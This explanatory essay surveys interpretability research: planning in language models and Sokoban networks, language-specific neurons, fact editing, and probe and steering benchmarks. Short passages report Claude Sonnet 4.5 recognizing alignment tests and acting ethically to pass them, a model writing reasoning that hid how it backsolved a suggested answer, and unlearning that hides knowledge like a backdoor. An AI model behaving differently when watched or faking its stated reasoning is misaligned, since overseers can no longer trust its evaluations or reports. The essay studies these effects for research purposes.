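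So in a further test, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the changed one, then had the models finish each line while still pushing them towards the new rhyme. If a model had planned the changed line around that rhyme, it should have been more likely to reach the rhyme from that line than from the original. For example, "illuminating the path of a lone white" prepares for "rabbit" much better than "illuminating the peaceful" does. But the models were about equally likely to reach the new rhyme from either line.

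The larger models showed some signs of planning short phrases. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen strengthened features like this one while models continued simple stories. The models often wrote the corresponding word, and larger ones were more likely to build a suitable phrase around it. But few continuations made sense, contained the word and prepared for it.

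These results weaken one argument for higher-level explanation, which is that a description like "the model plans its rhymes" will apply to many models even if their neurons differ. That description seems to be true of Haiku in some poems and mostly false of Qwen-3, although both can write rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen also think that each Qwen-3 model learns to plan in some tasks but not others, and has no single planning mechanism. For example, a model can plan "an accountant" without being able to plan its couplets.

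They suggest that ordinary training may give models little reason to plan. When a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives rewards for the results, might put more pressure on it to plan.

### Finding the plan in Sokoban

Networks that learn games face this pressure directly, because a bad move leaves them in a worse position. In 2024 Jenner and colleagues found evidence that a chess-playing network looks ahead, but they didn't investigate whether it could plan more generally. Two later studies examined planning more fully using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

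Both studies used the same kind of network, called a DRC, which learned to play by reinforcement learning. It has no built-in component for simulating moves. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. These channels are the network's closest equivalent to neurons in a language model.

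In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that the network's plan might represent, for each square, which way the network will next push a box off that square, if at all, and from which direction the player will next step onto it. They trained probes to read these two things from the network's activations.

Each simple probe used only the 32 numbers a layer held for a single square and predicted up, down, left, right or never. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

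The arrows also changed in ways that suggested a search. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, the network appeared to start with an obvious route, then replace it with a longer one because the first was blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves at the start, the arrows became a better prediction of what the network eventually did.

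To check that the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one:

new activations at a square = old activations + probe's vector for the chosen answer

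An intervention succeeded if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. In the third layer, interventions to redirect the player succeeded in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. Interventions to redirect a box succeeded in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random vectors. The box results were weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random vectors.

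This is strong evidence that the network's plans affect its behaviour. It is less direct evidence that a later step shapes earlier ones, because the researchers also changed the direction at the start of the long route. Changing only a distant step would have tested that better. Bush and colleagues also described the search mainly from pictures of the arrows, so they could say what it looked like but not how the network carried it out.

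### From the plan to the weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) answered much of that second question. They inspected all 96 channels of a different trained network of the same kind and found that many directly represent a planned direction. For example, if a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there.

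In all, 59 channels held parts of the plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had stored from the previous move, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by only 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of channels in the first group doesn't fully explain the difference.

Because individual channels held the plan, the researchers could read the weights between them as rules for changing it. One set of weights starts a route beside each box and each target. Another set extends a route by one square. A simplified corridor shows why it helps to work from both ends. Suppose a box is on square 1 and its target is on square 7, so the network has to push the box right from squares 1 to 6:

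| Extensions so far | Squares marked "push right" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 6 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

Working from the box alone would take five extensions. The real network also has weights that turn a route around a corner. These are smaller than the weights for going straight, so a route tends to turn only when it has to.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a route also spread these values along it, which weakens a route that leads to a dead end. Negative values from an obstacle at the end of a route travel back to its beginning, so a problem several pushes ahead can change the first push. The definition of planning requires this influence of later steps on earlier ones.

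Taufeeque and colleagues tested the role of the negative values by making them positive. In one puzzle, the network then planned a route through a wall. They repeated the test on examples, drawn from 512 puzzles, in which a planned step had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The change stopped the step from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% of cases in the channels for moves coming up soon, where negative values also have other uses.

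Finally, the network has to choose between routes. At each square, the channels for different directions suppress one another, so the strongest usually wins. When the researchers removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels in a puzzle with two equally good routes, both routes remained active.

### What the weights added

The network usually takes short routes because it extends all routes at the same speed and so finishes the short ones first. Taufeeque and colleagues found nothing in the plan that measured a route's length. Someone watching the network play would probably conclude that it prefers short routes, and this is a good higher-level explanation. Such a preference would make sense because the network lost a small amount of reward for every move.

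This suggested an experiment that the behaviour alone would not have suggested. The researchers gave the network two partly completed routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one. Anyone who assumed that the network simply preferred short routes would have predicted the first choice incorrectly.

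The weights also explained why the network failed on boards much larger than the ten-square-wide boards it had trained on. Its plans faded before they reached the target. For example, it could solve a zigzag puzzle only up to 15 squares wide. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend plans by 1.2, it could solve the puzzle at widths up to 25. Larger increases could make the plans chaotic.

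Knowing the channels made some interventions more effective too. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make their network choose a different move by changing either the channels or the directions that probes had found:

| Part of the plan | Success when changing channels | Success when using probes |
|---|---|---|
| Box movements | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Player movements | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The difference for boxes is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the difference for the player is too large for that. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also relied on channels that correlate with the plan but don't control it. These rates can't be compared with those of Bush and colleagues, who studied another network and counted an intervention as successful only if it changed the whole solution.

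So the low-level explanation covered how the network builds a plan, how it abandons one and when it will make an odd choice. Bush and colleagues had shown that there was a plan but could not have derived these details from their probes. This is the clearest support for the bottom-up view in research on planning.

The low-level explanation didn't strictly depend on the earlier probes. Taufeeque and colleagues worked on a different network, so they couldn't have used the vectors that Bush and colleagues had found. In principle, someone could have started with the channels and noticed that some of them activate along a box's future path.

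In practice, however, Taufeeque and colleagues already knew a lot about what to look for. Earlier probes had shown that networks of this kind represent future moves, and they credit Bush and colleagues with noticing that the network searches from both ends. They checked the meaning of each channel by comparing it with where the boxes and the player later went, which is the same information the probes had learned to predict. The current board alone accounted for the channels poorly, so they needed the idea of a planned move even to describe the network's parts.

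Their account is incomplete. They couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, and they can't explain how the network decides to switch from one box to another. Small changes to the puzzle that should be irrelevant, such as moving the player by one square, sometimes change the plan for reasons they don't understand. But they found similar channels and weights in four more networks trained from different starting points, so the explanation probably applies generally to networks of this kind that play Sokoban.

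It is much less clear that the same approach would work for a language model. A DRC keeps a separate set of numbers for every square of the board, so researchers can read each channel as a map. It also has only 96 channels, and the same weights apply at every square. The second line of a couplet has no such layout, and a plan to end it with "rabbit" may involve many of the model's hundreds of thousands of neurons. To repeat this success on a rhyme, researchers would first need to find the neurons that carry the planned word, and they could use the feature-based experiments to work out where in the text to look.

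### Plans behind written reasoning

Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer can also write out their plans. *Thought Anchors* (2025) explains this kind of reasoning in terms of sentences, which are much larger units than neurons or features. A sentence-level explanation suits a model that writes "first I will find the area" and then does so, because anyone can read the plan and check whether the later sentences follow it.

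However, the plan that shapes a model's reasoning may differ from the one it writes down. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to work out the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, a calculation too hard for it to do internally. They also told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The features they traced suggested that it had instead divided 4 by 5 to get a number that would lead to the answer it was given.

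This fits the definition of planning well, because the model used a later answer to choose an earlier step. Suppressing the features for 4 or for division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to end at the new one.

A researcher can change the suggested answer without access to the inside of the model, so someone who studied only the sentences could have discovered that the model was working backwards. The features added an account of the division step that the model never wrote down. They didn't explain why the model relied on the suggestion, because that depends on what the model attended to, and the tracing method takes attention as given.

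## How languages and facts are stored

A model's knowledge of French and of facts such as Paris being the capital of France must be stored in its weights, unlike a plan for a rhyme, which exists only while the model is writing a particular poem. Researchers trying to locate this knowledge in the network first looked for it in single neurons.

### Neurons for a language

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters using sparse probes, which can read only a few neurons. They averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and trained a probe to identify the passage's language from these averages. If a probe limited to one neuron succeeded, that neuron's average activation was enough to identify French passages.

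A neuron that responds only to French nouns would also have a high average activation in French passages. To rule this out, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation on every token, and the French neuron was active on French text in general and on little else. They think such neurons help a model with tokens whose meaning depends on context, such as "pain", which means bread in French.

They then held the French neuron at zero. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, the loss on French text rose by 8% on average, while the loss on other text barely changed. In the largest, which has about 524,000 neurons, the loss on French text rose by only 0.2%. So even in the smallest model, most of the ability to predict French text didn't depend on this neuron.

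Gurnee and colleagues were also careful about the label because the neuron was active on French names in non-French text. It might also have responded to something so rare that they would have had to search billions of tokens to find it.

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for larger sets of neurons. They ran models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of several languages and recorded how often each neuron was active. They then calculated

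share for a language = how often the neuron is active in it / total of these figures for all languages

entropy = −(sum of share × ln(share) over all languages)

Entropy is low when a neuron is active mainly in one or two languages. For example, a neuron that is active on 72% of French tokens, 4% of Spanish ones and 4% of English ones has shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, which give an entropy of about 0.39. A neuron that is active on 60% of tokens in all three languages has an entropy of 1.10. But a neuron that is active on 1.8% of French tokens and 0.1% of Spanish and English ones also scores 0.39, although it is rarely active in any language. Tang and colleagues therefore took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and kept only those that were often active in at least one language. For the largest model, LLaMA-2 70B, the threshold was 51.5% of tokens.

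In that model they found about 23,000 language-specific neurons. They set the neurons for one language at a time to zero, asked the model questions in several languages, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10:

| Neurons switched off | French answers | Spanish answers | Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 3.51 | 4.30 |
| Random | 4.22 | 3.35 | 4.18 |
| French | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.69 |
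| Spanish | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.51 |
| Chinese | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.46 |

Switching off the random neurons made little difference, so the selected ones clearly matter. But switching off the Spanish neurons damaged French almost as much as switching off the French ones did. "Neurons for French" therefore describes at least some of them too narrowly.

The method also doesn't measure what the neurons output. Tang and colleagues counted a gated neuron as active whenever its gate was open, regardless of the sign of the other product, so two "French" neurons could have opposite effects on the same French word.

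### Later work on language neurons

Other researchers have since found overlaps like the one between French and Spanish. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) reports that languages in the same family share more of their language-specific neurons. It also reports that these shared neurons are still separate from the ones a model needs for general understanding and reasoning.

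The number of neurons that a method assigns to a language doesn't reliably indicate how well the model handles that language. Tang and colleagues found only 836 neurons for English in LLaMA-2 70B and between 4,980 and 6,154 for each of the other six languages, although the model was trained mostly on English text. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* found almost no Chinese-specific neurons in a version of Llama in which Chinese was dominant. But a dominant language doesn't always have few neurons of its own, since the paper also found many English-specific neurons in two other models.

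*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) reports that language neurons don't help with cross-lingual transfer, in which skills learned in one language help in another. The hope was that they would, since neurons that held a model's ability in a language might be a good place to improve it.

However, neurons that respond to context have become easier to find. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) studied attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small whose attention is spread over many tokens and depends little on what those tokens are. Together, these heads give the neurons roughly a weighted sum of the surrounding text. Gibson used this to find hundreds of context-sensitive neurons from the model's weights and a single sample text, without running the model on a large collection of texts.

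### One meaning in several languages

Studies of learned features seemed to point the other way. Using the same method as in their rhyming experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including features for smallness and for opposites. These activated features for largeness, while language-specific features helped the model answer in the right language.

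Language neurons and shared features are compatible because they mostly belong to different stages of the computation. When a French prompt asks for the opposite of "petit", a model can first convert the word into a representation of smallness, then find the opposite as it would for an English prompt, and finally convert largeness into "grand". Only the first and last stages need anything specific to French.

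The positions of language-specific neurons fit this account. Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 of them in the second layer of LLaMA-2 70B, about 100 in each layer from the 5th to the 47th, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. They also proposed much the same three stages.

In one example of the last stage failing, the researchers asked the model, in simplified Chinese, to describe standing on top of Mount Everest. With the neurons for simplified Chinese switched off, it answered in a mixture of traditional Chinese and English, but still described an excited climber on Everest. The neurons were necessary for writing simplified Chinese, but the model could work out what to write without them.

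### Swapping Spanish for French

In July 2026, Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of what a model uses its representation of a language for. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds a direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the stream in that direction makes the model more likely to write the token, immediately or later.

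To find these directions for one layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the stream at that layer would change the final stream, at the same token and at later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts and multiply it by the matrix that turns the final stream into scores for tokens. A direction might promote "Spanish" in only one unusual prompt, so they average to find directions that generally tend to make the model say "Spanish" when there is a reason to.

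Researchers can then swap one concept for another. Suppose the stream has three numbers, the direction for "Spanish" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "French" is (0, 1, 0). If the stream is (4, 0.5, 7), swapping the two concepts exchanges the first two numbers and gives (0.5, 4, 7). The 7, which stands for everything else the stream represents, stays the same.

Using this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found more evidence that languages share meanings inside the model. They asked it in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. When they swapped these for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

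They suggest that the model in some sense thinks in English, but the lens can label a direction only with a token. If a representation of largeness belonged to no language, the lens would still label it with whichever word it most often leads to, which could well be English. Swapping that representation would then have the same effect as swapping a truly English one.

For the language test, they took eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They gave the model several tasks involving each passage and made the swap at the tokens of the question. With a Spanish passage and "Spanish" swapped for "French", these were the results:

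| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in this language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

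Across the eight passages, the answers to questions like the first four changed to match the swap on almost every trial, while the model's output on the other two tasks barely changed. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks. So the model represented "Spanish" even when it was continuing the passage, but didn't seem to use that representation to choose Spanish words.

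One weakness is that the swap left out the tokens of the passage itself, so the continuation might still depend on the "Spanish" direction there. In a second experiment, the model continued a text with lines of about 46 characters and broke its own lines at the right point. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties at every token didn't change this, but the lens hadn't shown any numbers, so there was little to swap.

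When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A question can therefore make the model represent information in this form, even if the model otherwise uses that information without doing so.

Stronger evidence about continuation comes from an experiment in which researchers suppressed the ten most active lens directions at every token, over a range of layers. The model could still write fluently, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. The researchers didn't suppress words the model was already likely to write next, to avoid just blocking the answer. This makes the result easier to interpret, but it also means they didn't remove everything the lens can detect.

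### Whether neuron descriptions could have shown this

A description of when a neuron activates would probably have missed the difference between these tasks. A neuron that responds to Spanish text would be active while the model read the passage, whatever the question was. "Active on Spanish text" would be correct each time, but it would not show whether the model was using that neuron to name the language or to write in it.

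Describing what each neuron writes would help more. Some neurons might add the "Spanish" direction to the stream, while others might make particular Spanish words more likely. From this, someone could guess that the two groups have different functions. Tigges and colleagues also trace which later neurons use a neuron's output, and this might show that the groups feed into different parts of the model.

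But to find out which group matters for which task, a researcher would have to change the activations and compare the tasks. Tang and colleagues changed activations in 2024, but they measured how well models predicted text and answered questions in each language. They didn't test whether a model could name the language of a passage while its neurons for that language were off. If the model could name a language that it could no longer write, that test might have revealed part of the distinction with neurons alone.

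The higher-level method made the distinction easier to find because it changes a variable, the name of the language, without requiring a list of the neurons that produce it. The choice of tasks, which came from theories of human consciousness, was just as important. In global workspace theory, the brain makes a small part of its information available for speech and reasoning while specialized processes do the rest of its work. The researchers looked for a similar division in language models, a comparison they would not have drawn from a catalogue of neurons alone.

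The J-lens covers only concepts whose name is a single token, though the researchers have ways of extending it, and its output was mostly unreadable in about the first third of the model. It can detect that the model has the word "Spanish" available, but it doesn't explain how the model writes grammatical Spanish without using that word. To explain this, researchers may have to study the early and late layers, where Tang and colleagues found most of their language neurons.

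### Locating and editing a fact

Facts seem easier to locate than languages because each one is so small. The best-known attempt is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who developed a method called causal tracing. It uses three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and save all its activations.
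2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation at one token and layer, and see how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

If the probability is 0.9 in the first run, 0.1 in the second and 0.4 in the third, restoring that activation has an effect of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Meng and colleagues repeated the third run for every token and layer, and found that MLPs in the middle layers had a large effect at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Space Needle". They concluded that these MLPs look up facts about the subject.

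They then changed facts by editing one of these MLPs. Its output is W × k, where k is the list of its neurons' activations at the last token of the subject and each column of W is one neuron's output vector. To replace this output with a new vector v, the simplest edit is

new W = W + (v − W × k) × kᵀ / (k · k)

Suppose an MLP has two neurons with output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their activations for "Eiffel Tower" are 2 and 0. The MLP adds (2, 0) to the stream, which leads to "Paris". If adding (0, 3) would lead to "Rome", the edit changes the first neuron's output vector to (0, 1.5), so the MLP adds 2 × (0, 1.5) = (0, 3). The edit doesn't change the second neuron's output vector because that neuron was inactive.

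The real formula has an extra term that protects the model's other knowledge. In a real MLP, many neurons are active at once, so the edit changes many output vectors slightly. A successful edit doesn't show that any single neuron held the fact.

A successful edit doesn't confirm the location either. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) points out that many studies had checked a location by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed. This check can't show that edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger, that the edit had to be made there, or that no other place would have worked better.

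Hase and colleagues found that the location causal tracing gave for a fact did not predict where an edit would work best. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. In one variant of the editing task, the tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

The way layers add to the residual stream helps explain this. Suppose an MLP in layer 6 adds 3 to the score for "Paris". An edit that makes layer 15 add 5 to the score for "Rome" can change the answer without removing the old fact, because the 5 outweighs the 3 that layer 6 still adds.

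This counts against a simple version of the scaffold argument, in which a map of where things are shows researchers where to intervene. Causal tracing gave them a map of the layers that matter, but it was a poor guide to editing. However, that map didn't describe what the neurons in those layers do. A map of every path by which "Paris" reaches the output might have been more useful, because researchers would know what a new fact had to outweigh.

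### Facts spread over readable neurons

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked for such paths at the level of neurons. They used the J-lens to find which words each neuron's output vector promotes, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. They usually had to switch off many neurons, most of them related to the fact, to stop the model from recalling it. They also found that the model recalls a fact through several interpretable paths.

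Having several paths would explain why switching off one neuron rarely changes the answer. Suppose "Paris" has a score of 12, the next best answer has a score of 5, and 20 neurons each add 0.6 to the score for "Paris". Switching off any one of them lowers the score to 11.4, so the answer stays the same. The answer changes only once 12 of them are off and the score has fallen to 4.8.

Shone and Dunlap conclude that a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable. This removes one objection to studying neurons, since researchers had feared that each neuron's part in such a fact would be meaningless.

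But "related to the fact" may be an easy standard to meet. In a prompt about the capital of France, many active neurons probably have something to do with France, including some that don't affect the answer. A fair comparison would count how often equally active neurons with no effect on the answer also represent related concepts. A stricter test would show someone only the descriptions of the neurons that affect the answer, without the prompt or the answer, and ask which fact the model is recalling. They would probably guess correctly from "France", "capital cities" and "Paris", but might not from "Europe", "government" and "large cities".

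The neurons may also be readable even if no single neuron represents a whole fact. The neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the fourth Gospel contributes only a word. The model's recall that John wrote the Gospel depends on what activates this neuron in that context and on the other neurons that add to the same answer.

The J-lens experiments also separate a fact from its subject. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Swapping the internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant" changes the answer to 6. In 50 such prompts, swapping in a randomly chosen alternative gave the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

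To check whether the direction for "spider" itself contained the answer 8, the researchers compared these animal swaps with direct swaps of one answer for another. Swapping the animal took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then finds the number of legs, so the fact about spiders' legs is stored partly in the later weights that respond to "spider".

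### Present, readable or used

People who say that a model stores something in a unit may mean that the information is present there, that someone can read it from the unit, or that the model uses it. The evidence can be good for one of these claims and poor for the others.

A model can retain information that it no longer uses. Unlearning methods train a model to lose hazardous knowledge, and developers usually judge them by whether the model's answers get worse. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Some appeared to work much like a backdoor, a mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. If the hazardous topic is the trigger, the answers get worse while the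 facts remain in the weights. Low scores would then be weak evidence that the knowledge can't be recovered.

A model may also make little use of information that is easy to read from its activations. In *Verbalizable Representations*, researchers recorded Sonnet 4.5's activations for prompts such as "Tell me about soccer", subtracted the average for other concepts, and split each result into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. But when they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, swapping the lens part brought the new sport into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so only 5% of the time.

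A probe trained on those activations could therefore succeed by reading the larger part and still be a poor guide to what the model would report. The remainder may well matter for something else, such as writing fluently about soccer. Whether the model uses a representation depends on the task, as it did for "Spanish".

Changing a representation can redirect a task that doesn't need it. When the researchers replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, the model answered as if the prompts had mentioned China. Similar swaps of countries, months, animals and number words gave the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Yet they also report that the model can recall a single fact without its lens directions. A successful swap shows that the representation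 can affect the answer, but researchers have to remove it to find out whether the model needs it.

Each of the three meanings requires different evidence. If a neuron is active mainly on French text, it carries information about the language, and a probe on that neuron alone can detect French. If the model writes worse French when the neuron is removed, the model uses it to write French. Neither result shows that the neuron is necessary for recognizing French or for recalling who Victor Hugo was.

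## Which level gives better tools for finding and changing behaviour

A tool that detects harmful requests needs only information present in a model's activations, but a tool that changes the model's behaviour has to act on something the model uses. Researchers can compare either kind of tool by how well it works, without first agreeing on what a good explanation is. If the scaffold argument is right that low-level knowledge improves experiments, that knowledge should let researchers do something they can't do with simpler tools. If higher-level methods are enough, researchers should be able to get the same results with less effort by using a probe or a well-written prompt.

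Most of these comparisons have used sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. Researchers use these features in the order that Cammarata recommends for neurons, even though the features aren't a network's smallest parts. They first break the activations into features and then decide which ones matter for a task, whereas with a probe they choose the concept first.

### Detecting harmful requests

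In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind compared how well the two approaches recognize harmful intent in a user's request. An ordinary linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight and sums the results. A high total classifies the request as harmful. To use an autoencoder instead, the team converted the activations into features and trained a probe on a few of them.

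Nanda and colleagues expected the autoencoder to help with unfamiliar requests, but later wrote that this prediction seems to have been mostly wrong. They had expected it to help because an ordinary probe can learn anything that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, including incidental differences such as length, and a probe that uses only a few recognizable features is less likely to do this.

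The ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of request they weren't trained on. No single feature was good enough. Probes with about 20 features did well on the kinds of request they were trained on but clearly worse on others.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. Suppose the activations for a disguised request are (2, 1, 0.3), and only the last number indicates that it is harmful. If the autoencoder rewrites this as (2, 1, 0), no probe trained on the result can detect the harm. The team found that ordinary probes also did worse on unfamiliar requests when given only the autoencoder's version of the activations.

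Nanda and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are good at finding things nobody expected, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for get better results by collecting examples of it. They therefore gave autoencoders lower priority. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself a convert to probes, which he finds simple and boring but effective.

### Steering in AxBench

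Steering means pushing a model towards a chosen topic or kind of behaviour. *AxBench* (2025) compared methods for detecting 500 concepts and steering models towards them. The concepts came from the labels of existing autoencoder features for Google's Gemma 2 models.

In the steering task, a model had to follow an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem", while bringing in a concept such as baseball. Another language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for its fluency, for how well it followed the instruction and for how well it included the concept. The overall score was

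score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a good poem about the sea scores 0, and so does the word "baseball" repeated a hundred times.

The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random passage containing the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing would score 0.5. These are averages over two sizes of model and two layers in each:

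| Method | Detection (out of 1) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the model's weights) | – | 0.615 |
| Average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
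| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Autoencoder features with their existing labels did badly at detection, largely because of the labels. Using labelled examples to choose the features greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering at all.

The linear probe was one of the best detectors but had the lowest steering score in the table, so someone who wants to both detect and change behaviour may need two different directions.

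In *AxBench*, prompting did best at steering a model to mention a topic such as baseball, and it requires no knowledge of the model's internals at any level. So the paper gives little support to either side of the dispute about levels.

### The dispute over AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* underestimated autoencoders. The feature labels came from language models and may have been wrong. *AxBench* also used the same steering strength for every feature, although some may need more than others.

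Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their own posts by topic. They looked for features that were active on most posts with a given tag and on few others. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches. For each match, they tried 20 strengths, chose the best one using some responses, and measured its score on others.

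With these changes, features from several forums steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. They still did worse than prompting overall, but came close when Jørgensen and Hansen considered only how well each response included the concept.

Checking a feature's likely effect on the output beforehand also made little difference. Features matched to a tag using only the inputs that activate them mostly steered the model towards the tag's topic. This result is more encouraging for autoencoders than the one in *AxBench*, where choosing features with labelled examples didn't help with steering.

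The comparison with LoRA is less convincing. The LoRA score came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen found that prompting also did better on their new labels than on the old ones. They suggest that the model understands these simpler labels better. If so, LoRA might also do better on them, and a fair comparison would require training it on the same 50 topics. Results from the 50 best matches also show only that some features steer well. A researcher who needs to steer a particular behaviour may find that no feature matches it.

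Jørgensen and Hansen also noticed that the model rating the responses sometimes gave them 0 for including the concept when they were clearly about it. They describe steering as a controlled way of damaging a model, which makes it more suitable for research than for products.

### What successful steering leaves open

Jørgensen and Hansen think steering can help confirm a feature's label. If strengthening a "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball, the label probably isn't an accident of the texts researchers used to find it.

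The label "baseball" could still be wrong, because the steering experiments held each feature at a fixed high value on every token, while a feature is normally active on only a few. Suppose a feature represents tables of sports statistics. Forcing it on at every token might produce text about baseball, because baseball writing is full of statistics. The steering would succeed even though "baseball" is a bad description of what the feature does in ordinary text. To separate the two labels, researchers could check whether the feature is active in a baseball story that contains no statistics.

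Knowing how a feature connects to the rest of the network may help researchers choose one that will steer the model's behaviour, according to preliminary work Anthropic published in May 2026, *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*. If the result holds up, it will be a small example of what the scaffold argument predicts, because researchers could use knowledge of the parts to choose an intervention. It would not show that the features' labels were right.

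### Starting from the task

In their pragmatic approach, Nanda and colleagues start with a problem and use the simplest method that solves it. Their main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them.

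When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, a simple version of the method used in representation engineering. Autoencoder features did no better, despite years of work on them. Nanda and colleagues add that the vector was useful even though the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model.

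A prompt would be a less obvious solution here than it was for baseball, because a model that can recognize a test might also recognize that an instruction to ignore the test is part of the test. Better test data would help, but Nanda and colleagues think it is very difficult to make tests realistic enough to fool a capable model for long.

They recommend choosing a goal, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested, and then a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that tracks progress towards that goal. They advise researchers to begin with prompts, probes, steering and the model's written reasoning, and to develop more complicated methods only if these fail. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but they should set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then find a task that tests what they think they have learned.

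This advice comes partly from regret about 2024, much of which the team spent on autoencoders. They measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with a given number of features. The reconstructions improved, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would let them do. They learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests. They now want to judge ambitious reverse-engineering by what it lets people do, but they don't say it should stop.

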